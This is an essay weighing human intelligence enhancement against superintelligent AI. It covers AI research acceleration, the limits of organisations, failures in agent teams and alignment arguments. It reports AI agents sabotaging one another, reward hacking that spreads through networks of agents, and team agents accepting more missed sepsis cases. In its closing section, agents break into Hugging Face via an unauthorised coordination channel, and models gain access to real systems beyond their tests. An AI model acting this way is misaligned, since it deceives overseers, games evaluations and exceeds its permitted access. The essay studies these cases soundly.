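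*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling OpenAI's result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fits, because many of the best mathematicians had spent years on these problems. But people helped direct both November proofs, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can get instant feedback from a program that checks its work. A famous theorem may also have little practical use. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how scientists model weather or climate.

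### Has the loop begun?

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. It adds that people still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

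The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

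The estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3, and it gets only 1.4 on the main benchmark index when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

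The result surprised some specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that AI research there could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

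Doubling the pace halves the time each step takes, but it doesn't show that the pace will keep doubling. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in useful work.

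The second stage is less certain. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million brilliant agents might have to wait for the same chips. A doubling at Anthropic is strong evidence against some economists' argument that this shortage would prevent any large speed-up, but the shortage could still become serious later. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, so researchers could not discover them until someone had built enough data centres. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely than before, but far from inevitable.

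### What advocates expect to gain

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expects them to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, preventing nearly all infectious disease, curing most cancers and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. He argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology. Talented people often make these discoveries with methods that were available years earlier, so more talent should bring them sooner.

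This is a major difference between the two routes for people alive today. Embryo selection can't help a sixty-year-old with cancer, but a machine that found a cure could save that person's life.

OpenAI adds that automated research would make advanced intelligence cheap enough for people everywhere to use. It also hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment, protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. Some of this work would address problems that AI itself creates.

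Superintelligence might also protect people from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. Bostrom made this argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), using advanced nanotechnology as his example. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both it and the later arrival of superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that came first and went well could deal with nanotechnology. Suppose each carries a 10% risk of disaster. The combined risk would be 19%, but a good superintelligence could keep the total close to 10%. The argument depends on the estimate of the risk from superintelligence, and it fails if hurrying makes that risk much higher.

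### Is intelligence one quantity?

Some critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, think the idea of superintelligence rests on a mistake. Pinker has been sceptical of AI doomsday scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* (Pinker, 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). He objects that people wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can rise from animals to humans to machines, whereas he sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is "good at solving some problems but not others" (quoted in Scott Alexander, 2026, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*).

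The writer Kevin Kelly argues along the same lines in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone, yet nobody would rank either above a person. Kelly concludes that minds differ in kind and that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever exactly "intelligent" means. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each skill. He recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as miscounting three trophies on a table. GPT-4 could count them, and a few years later an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem.

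The results of 2026 have badly weakened the prediction that AI would stay limited to narrow skills or stop improving below the human level. Kelly's point about meaning also matters less than it seems. A superintelligence has to outperform people in nearly every field, and a machine could do that one field at a time even if there is no single scale of intelligence.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that progress is uneven. The models that METR tested could do long programming tasks but could not design one useful test. The research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not how much better, because one more point on a test may represent a tiny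 improvement or a huge one. If so, nobody can yet say whether intelligence itself is growing exponentially, even though time horizons are.

### What would slow any mind down

Pinker's other objection is that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough thinking could solve a problem such as cancer by itself. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, then:

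**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four for design and analysis and six for trials in patients. A mind that thought a thousand times faster would finish the design and analysis in a day and a half, but the trials would still take six years, so the whole project would be only 1.7 times as fast.

The same limit applies to science in general. If AI lets researchers think of hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the bottleneck moves to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

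Amodei accepts that experiments, scarce data and human institutions will limit progress at first, so he predicts that biology will move at ten times its normal pace rather than a thousand. He expects a superintelligence to find ways around many of these limits by designing more informative experiments and running more of them in parallel. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold is an example of both the speed that AI can bring and its reliance on experimental data. It predicts a protein's shape in minutes, where a laboratory can take months or years, but it learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had determined over half a century.

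Moderna's scientists designed their Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. A superintelligence could have saved little time on the design. It might have shortened the decades of earlier research that made such quick design possible, and perhaps some of the trials and manufacturing, but it would still have had to wait to see whether vaccinated people fell ill.

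The results of 2026 do not answer this objection, because a proof needs no laboratory or volunteers. The objection applies less to AI research, which is done mostly on computers, so machines might become superintelligent years before they cure many diseases. Enhanced scientists would have to wait for the same trials, and would first need two decades to grow up.

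## Which route overcomes the limits of human organisation?

Most large projects need many minds, however capable each is, so both routes depend partly on how well those minds work together. Enhancement would probably improve human organisations somewhat. AI could go further, because copies of a program can share knowledge and goals in ways people cannot. But teams of AI agents in 2026 still repeated several familiar human failures.

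### Why groups waste what their members know

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that people at work can't compare every possible choice. They lack the information, time and attention, so they usually take the first option that seems good enough. Simon later called this bounded rationality. An organisation deals with this limit by splitting a large decision into parts small enough for one person, but its members then have to fit the parts together.

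This takes a lot of talking. In a group of *n* people:

**number of pairs = n(n − 1)/2**

A group of ten has 45 pairs of people to keep in touch, and a group of a hundred has 4,950, or 110 times as many. A hierarchy avoids most of this work. If everyone except the head reports to one manager, a hundred people need only 99 links.

The drawback is that information has to pass through more people. A company with 10,000 workers and ten people under each manager has 1,111 managers in four layers. A worker's report goes through four conversations before it reaches the head of the company. If each conversation preserves 80% of what matters, only 41% arrives.

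Kenneth Arrow, another economist, argued in *The Limits of Organization* (1974) that even when information is easy to collect, somebody has to spend time understanding it. Organisations save time by developing codes, such as technical terms, standard forms and routines. Members need years to learn a code, which makes it hard to change, so an organisation may handle familiar information well but miss anything its code doesn't cover.

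Members of an organisation also have interests of their own. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

Groups can fail to pool their knowledge even when everyone wants the same thing. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer, while other facts, each known to only one member, favour the right one. Groups tend to discuss the shared facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 25 years of these experiments and found that groups with hidden profiles were about eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

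### Would smarter people organise better?

Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave groups a range of tasks and found that those that did well on one tended to do well on others. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* recounts that a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance. General intelligence explains a similar share in tests of individuals, so Woolley called the group factor collective intelligence. It had a correlation of only 0.15 with members' average IQ, and 0.26 with how well they could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

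Researchers are far from agreeing on whether a group's performance depends more on how its members interact or on their individual skill. If interaction matters more, raising everyone's IQ would do little for organisations. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) says the consensus favours interaction. But in three studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (2017) found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* lists other critics, including Credé and Howardson, whose reanalysis of six studies found that the collective intelligence factor explained little of how groups performed. Woolley has since revised the concept too. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) pooled data on 1,356 groups and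 divided collective intelligence into memory, attention and reasoning.

In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) put the correlation between a group's collective intelligence and its performance on a separate task at 0.26. More than half of the groups came from studies that did not control for members' IQ, so part of this correlation may reflect how intelligent the individual members were. *High-performing teams* cites a correlation of 0.31 between members' average intelligence and group performance. It found no significant role for emotion reading, turn-taking or the share of women.

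That figure gives a rough idea of what modest enhancement would do, though nobody has data on teams of people with IQs of 200. Average IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points across randomly chosen teams of four. Embryo-testing companies promise a gain of about seven points from selecting among ten embryos. If the correlation of 0.31 is entirely causal, giving every member seven more points would move a typical team from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. That gain would be valuable across a whole economy, but it would not transform any one organisation.

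Smarter people may also cooperate better. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people by intelligence and had them play a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying a partner, but both do better if they cooperate. Both groups started with similar rates of cooperation, but the rate rose among the more intelligent players until nearly everyone cooperated, and declined among the others. The smarter players seem to have been better at seeing that they would lose more later by betraying a partner. Intelligence helps in this way only when cooperation benefits people in the long run. If two executives want a job that only one can have, greater intelligence may make them better at undermining each other.

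Enhanced people would still speak slowly, and their unwritten knowledge would be lost when they died. Longer lives would reduce that loss but would also let founders and generals stay in charge longer.

### Better institutions are cheaper

Groups can improve without changing their members. In the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases made the volunteers' forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate in each of four years.

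Deliberation can help too. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some of them then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual guesses. Nobody had a stake in these factual questions, though, and agreement is harder when the answer determines who loses their budget.

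Older institutions deal with that problem by changing what people gain from honesty. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the examples of courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and reputation, which penalises deception. Neither makes anyone a better judge of the truth. Such methods can take effect within months rather than after a generation of children has grown up, and they would still be useful if enhancement or AI came later.

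### What copying would change

Economists have long asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. They mostly answer that it is hard to share knowledge and to get employees to do what the firm wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that these obstacles seem to come from human nature rather than from organisation itself. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could in principle design them not to shirk. Firms made of such agents might therefore grow much larger.

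In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a fully automated Google. Copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what the copies learn, so it doesn't depend on the filtered reports that reach a human chief executive. If a team does outstanding work, the firm copies the whole team to work on a thousand other projects.

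Patel is only "25% sure" that such firms will roughly fit this description, and he sees two problems. A firm that plans everything internally can lose touch with what customers want, so it still needs a market to test its decisions. Its shareholders would also know almost nothing about what the AI was doing. Copying might therefore remove conflicts of interest within the firm but worsen the conflict between the firm and its owners.

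Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had earlier examined how copying might affect loyalty. His example was a brain emulation that accepts deletion as long as other copies carry on its aims. Some people might agree to this because they think survival in a copy is as good as ordinary survival, while others might accept it as soldiers accept death for their country. An employer could thoroughly test a saved version of such an emulation for loyalty, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy before experience changed its values.

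If competition pushed wages down as far as Hanson expects, even a modest gain in productivity would let emulations that accepted deletion outbid those that resisted it. Shulman called a group of these self-sacrificing copies a superorganism. It could staff an entire government and police force with officials who never drifted from their original aims. Two rival states could enforce an arms treaty with joint inspection teams that included copies trusted by each side. The same methods could make a dictatorship permanent. A superorganism might start a war that destroyed 90% of its members, since it could replace them afterwards.

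The argument depends on the copies sharing a loyalty, but being copies does not guarantee this. Anthropic had three instances of the same Claude model work on one program and told each to translate it into a different programming language. The instances assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote malicious code disguised as another instance's work. With the newest model tested, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but the experiment shows that identical agents can have conflicting goals if their users give them conflicting instructions.

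### How OpenAI organised 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes project is the most impressive example so far of what a large AI organisation can do. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began on 1 September by setting agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others. Agents could exchange messages only within their own group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, the company asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it, so no group had to decide in advance which was right.

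Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that the agents could solve Navier–Stokes too, so they moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the new result. Later they used a coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a better-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it mid-project, whereas no human organisation could replace its whole staff with more capable versions of the same people within days.

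The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They did not all talk to one another, since 10,000 agents form some 50 million pairs, more than 18 for every message. On average, an agent sent about three messages an hour and wrote some 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, so most of the work was solitary thinking. Coordination came from how the agents were grouped and from the staff's decisions about what to share.

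OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Each million dollars works out to little more than a dollar per agent per hour.

The agents still worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The task was also unusually easy to organise, because all the agents were working towards the same result and a computer could check the proof, so nobody had to trust anybody else.

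Agents do much worse when their work has to fit together and no program can judge the result. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. The games were bad whether or not the agents had assigned roles or a chief executive. Agents running two older models often wrote code that conflicted with other agents' code and then abandoned it. Some newer models avoided conflict mainly because their agents hardly worked together.

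### Familiar failures in AI teams

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one experiment, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would already cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to accept in order to save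 money.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs built by a single agent, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so greater capability did not consistently make teams better or worse.

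Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists use this term when a bystander in a crowd is less likely to help because someone else might. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed harm, they were less likely to fix it. Accounting for these differences reduced the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

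Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Human organisations have long used both methods. The study covered only Claude models.

Good communication can also spread bad behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat also cheated.

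Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the share of cheaters first reached 11%, it had risen to 30%, or to only 12% when honest agents gave warnings. Cheating does not always spread. None of the agents in these networks cheated on a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

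Conflicting interests return when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everybody with teams in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios that involved four kinds of shared resource. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results for three of these kinds. The figures are percentages of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where they are percentages of urgent patients whom the agents fitted in properly.

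| What users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone, except in the largest teams |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a user's particular request about twice as often as a team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed it before reading the message. In the computing budget setting, larger teams were also more passive, with the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything falling from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

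The single agent had an advantage because it received everyone's requests at once, but the comparison still matters because people are likely to want their own agents. The fixes were ordinary management methods: a team leader, a clear order of priorities, or stricter rules for booking patients. They worked well, but someone needs the authority to impose them, and strangers whose agents meet online may have no common manager.

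Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, a weakness human groups share to a lesser degree. Averaging many people's guesses works partly because their mistakes differ. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently chose exactly the same name for their work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, showing each agent a different number raised the average from 6 jobs to 7.25, while showing them all the same number lowered it to about 5. Groups of agents also often fail at hidden profile tasks, in which members must combine facts that each holds separately. In Anthropic's version, groups of four running on most models chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The best model's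 groups reached about 85%.

AI therefore has the greater potential to overcome the limits of organisation, but it has done so mainly where agents share a goal and a computer can check their work. Elsewhere, agent teams need rules and clear responsibility, much as human teams do. Setting these up is easier with agents, because a developer can test a new structure thousands of times in simulation and copy the best one exactly.

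### Organisations without people

An organisation that works at this speed has little use for human members. If the messages in the Navier–Stokes project averaged 100 words, a person reading full time would need more than nine years to read them all. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) expresses the problem as a limit on how many subordinates a manager can have. If AI handles all routine coordination but each subordinate still takes up a fraction *f* of the manager's time with decisions that need a person, the limit is 1/*f*, or 50 subordinates at 2% each. If no decision needs a person, there is no limit, which gives firms a reason to remove people from decisions.

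*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes a future in which many companies keep a human board and some workers for jobs that suit people, but have "effectively no humans in management". Later, cheap robots take over many of the remaining jobs. This could happen even if no company wanted it, because if agents are faster and cheaper, firms that keep human managers lose business to firms that don't. People would keep their roles only where the law required a person or where their judgement was still better, as it was when OpenAI's staff chose which problem to pursue.

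Employees would lose power as well as wages. People who work for an organisation can strike, leak documents or refuse an order, and these powers matter because the organisation needs its staff. If governments and armies also stopped needing people, the public could lose much of its influence over society. The Challenger engineers failed to stop the launch, but they could object, and their testimony afterwards helped the public learn what had happened. A police force of loyal copies would have no one who might refuse an unlawful order or talk about it later.

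## Would enhanced people be safer than superintelligent machines?

The danger from a mind that could outthink everyone else would depend largely on what it wanted. Many supporters of enhancement expect enhanced people to want roughly what people want now, whereas a superintelligent machine might want almost anything. They have a good case for mild enhancement, but it weakens the further enhancement takes people beyond the present human range. Developers can also test and retrain a machine in ways that would not be possible with a person.

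### The argument from human starting values

The argument for enhancement runs as follows:

1. Enhanced people start with human emotions and have a human upbringing.
2. Their abilities grow in small steps, so others have time to notice if something goes wrong.
3. They live under the law, among people who can reward, criticise and punish them.
4. Their values will therefore stay close to ours.

A girl whose parents chose her as an embryo for her high predicted IQ would still grow up with parents, friends and teachers. She would probably feel guilt and affection without anyone having to engineer them. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) adds that human minds are much more alike than they seem. Despite their very different personalities, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains with nearly the same structure, and their minds would be very similar compared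 with the full range of possible minds.

The lives of very intelligent people give the argument some support. From 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman followed about 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs of 135 or more, and most of them grew up to lead fairly conventional lives. But his study covers only levels of intelligence that already exist.

### Why a trained machine might want something else

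Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers do not choose an AI's goals directly, but start with a network of random numbers and adjust it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. For example, a model whose goal is to help its users would act like one whose goal is to win their approval, as long as helping was the easiest way to win approval. If the second model became clever enough to win approval more easily by deceiving people, it would start to behave differently, and its developers might have had no warning.

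Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants. People evolved desires that used to help spread their genes, such as a taste for sugar and an interest in sex, rather than a desire to spread their genes. Once they were clever enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy those desires without helping to spread genes.

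Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a bad goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. A machine could therefore come into conflict with people even if harming them was not one of its goals.

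Some philosophers reply that a superintelligence would discover what is morally right and act on it. This requires that objective moral facts exist and that nobody can judge something wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Leonard Dung rejects this view in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*. He expects a superintelligence with harmful final goals to keep them, however good its moral judgement, and tentatively argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, could produce such a machine.

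These arguments show only that training may fail to produce good goals, not that it will. Parents, too, can only see how a child behaves, but evolution has already equipped the child for affection and shame, and the child will never become thousands of times more capable than its parents.

### Would human values survive enhancement?

Human values are easier to predict than alien ones, but they are not always safe. They include cruelty and the love of power. Stalin and Pol Pot had human emotions and a human upbringing, and both came to power without enhancement.

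Intelligence does not reliably make anyone kinder. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways it might. An intelligent agent might cooperate because it benefits from doing so, because it has acquired a lasting disposition to cooperate, or because it has come to value people for their own sake. They conclude that developers cannot rely on any of these in a very intelligent AI unless they design for it. The benefits of cooperation disappear when one side becomes much stronger. Cannon (2010) explains in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, a summary of a talk by Fox, that benevolence based on these benefits depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward.

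Fox and Shulman's point about machines and punishment also applies to people. A group of people far more intelligent than any judge or detective might be clever enough to escape the law, though a person with an IQ of 130 is not. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen raises this objection to his own project, human intelligence amplification (HIA), in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He suggests society would find it harder to teach such people its values, understand what they were doing and notice when they were lying. They might also see little reason to respect a society that did not live up to their standards.

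The claim that change comes in small steps has a similar weakness. Embryo-testing companies promise a gain of about seven IQ points, which would be a small step, but Benson-Tilsen hopes for 105 points, which would not. The argument from human values is therefore strongest for the smallest enhancements.

Benson-Tilsen's short post on "reflective stability" gives a more general reason to doubt that values stay fixed as intelligence rises. He argues that a highly capable mind must keep discovering things, and that some discoveries change how the mind works. Anything in the mind, including a goal, will probably disappear unless it has a specific way of lasting through these changes. He is writing about AI, but people who repeatedly altered their own brains would face the same problem. One reader doubted that even an extremely capable mind would rebuild itself so completely, and Benson-Tilsen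 agrees that some features would eventually become stable.

Unlike an enhanced adult, a child enhanced as an embryo would have no earlier, less intelligent self whose values she could lose. Her parents and teachers would have to pass their values on to someone who might soon find flaws in their reasoning. Parents of gifted children already manage this, but nobody knows whether it would work with a gap of 100 IQ points.

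### Does moral enhancement have to come first?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that making people more intelligent without making them morally better would increase the risk of catastrophe. They claimed that it is easier to do great harm than great good. Scientific progress puts the means of mass killing within reach of more people, and in a population of billions, a few will want to use them. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted researchers to urgently seek drugs or genetic methods that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They thought such methods should be compulsory for everyone if they ever became safe and effective.

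A simple calculation shows why they worry about small minorities:

**people willing and able = population × share willing × share able**

Suppose that making a new biological weapon takes an IQ of at least 145, and that one person in a million would want to use it, whatever their intelligence. If scores follow a bell curve, about 11 million of the world's 8.2 billion people are clever enough, and 11 of them would be willing. If everyone gained 15 points, one person in 44 would pass the threshold instead of one in 740, and the number willing and able would rise to more than 180. Moral enhancement would have to cut the share of willing people by 94% to bring the number back to 11. These figures are only an illustration, because real attackers also need money, training and materials. If designing vaccines took the same IQ, the number of people clever enough to do it would also rise 17-fold.

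In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris objected to nearly every step of Persson and Savulescu's argument. They had pointed to a gunman who killed 32 people within minutes and said that almost nobody could match this by saving lives. Harris replied that a passenger who stopped a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 probably saved all 290 people on board. A vaccine can also go on saving lives for as long as people use it.

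Persson and Savulescu (2011) answered in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that such rescues depend on a threat that a rescuer happens to be able to stop, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. A person needs many things to stay alive, so a protector has to maintain all of them but a killer has to remove only one. Colonists needed no medical knowledge to spread smallpox with infected blankets, but eradicating the disease took a vaccine and a ten-year campaign that covered every country.

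Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument here, but it settles less than it may seem to. In 2008 they argued only that scientific progress is worse "in one respect", and left open whether it is worse overall. They later suggested that technology has been harmful overall ever since it gave people the means to destroy all life, as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly. As Harris points out, moral enhancement also does nothing about asteroids, new diseases or honest mistakes. People die every day of causes that cleverer scientists might prevent, so waiting for moral enhancement could mean more deaths. Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to delay cognitive enhancement, because scientists may need it to discover moral enhancement in time.

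Harris thinks cognitive enhancement and education are the best available forms of moral enhancement. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which better reasoning can correct. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), a reply by Carter and Gordon, also disputes that the two aims can be separated. Persson and Savulescu accept that better reasoning helps, but say that people often know what is right and lack the motivation to do it. Harris had conceded this when he called people "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should.

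Harris's deeper objection concerns freedom. He argues that if a drug made it impossible to choose wrongly, choosing rightly would no longer be a virtue. Persson and Savulescu reply that a thoroughly decent person already finds some acts unthinkable, and nobody considers such a person unfree. The dispute sharpened when they imagined a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks those that would lead to atrocities. They defended it in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), arguing that it would protect victims and leave people extensive freedom. Harris responded in *Moral Blindness* (2016) by questioning whether anything can be a moral enhancement if it takes away the possibility of choosing to be good. A God Machine would also need to be aligned, and it would have more power than any of the people it policed.

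Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose a compromise in which researchers working on moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancement first. Once they had succeeded, the public could have cognitive enhancement too, provided they also accepted moral enhancement. This could work for a drug or an implant, which a clinic can withhold, but not for embryo selection, because nobody can tell which embryo will become a researcher and a newborn cannot accept conditions.

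The main practical difficulty is that no treatment reliably makes people more moral, and Persson and Savulescu admit that none is imminent. Kudlek (2022) reviewed the debate in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* and found it extremely polarised, with no consensus on any relevant question.

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) defends enhancement with the reversal test, an argument that Bostrom helped devise. Few people believe that making humanity less intelligent would lower the risk of extinction. It would be a coincidence if the present level were the safest, so raising it would probably help. But society may have adapted to the present level, in which case a sudden change in either direction could do harm. Benson-Tilsen also compares people who become more capable without becoming wiser to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not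 an adult's self-control.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the agents did this to steal the solutions to a benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

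The investigators report that at least one agent described another agent's actions as malicious and took no part in them. The investigation had limits, and one reader criticised OpenAI for tightly restricting the investigators' access.

The attack fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. By OpenAI's account, the agents broke into another company on their own to get the answers to a test. A system that training had rewarded for high scores might well behave this way. But the attack does not show that the agents had any lasting ambition beyond the evaluation or wished anyone harm.

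In a similar case, several of Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so people, as well as the models, had made a mistake.

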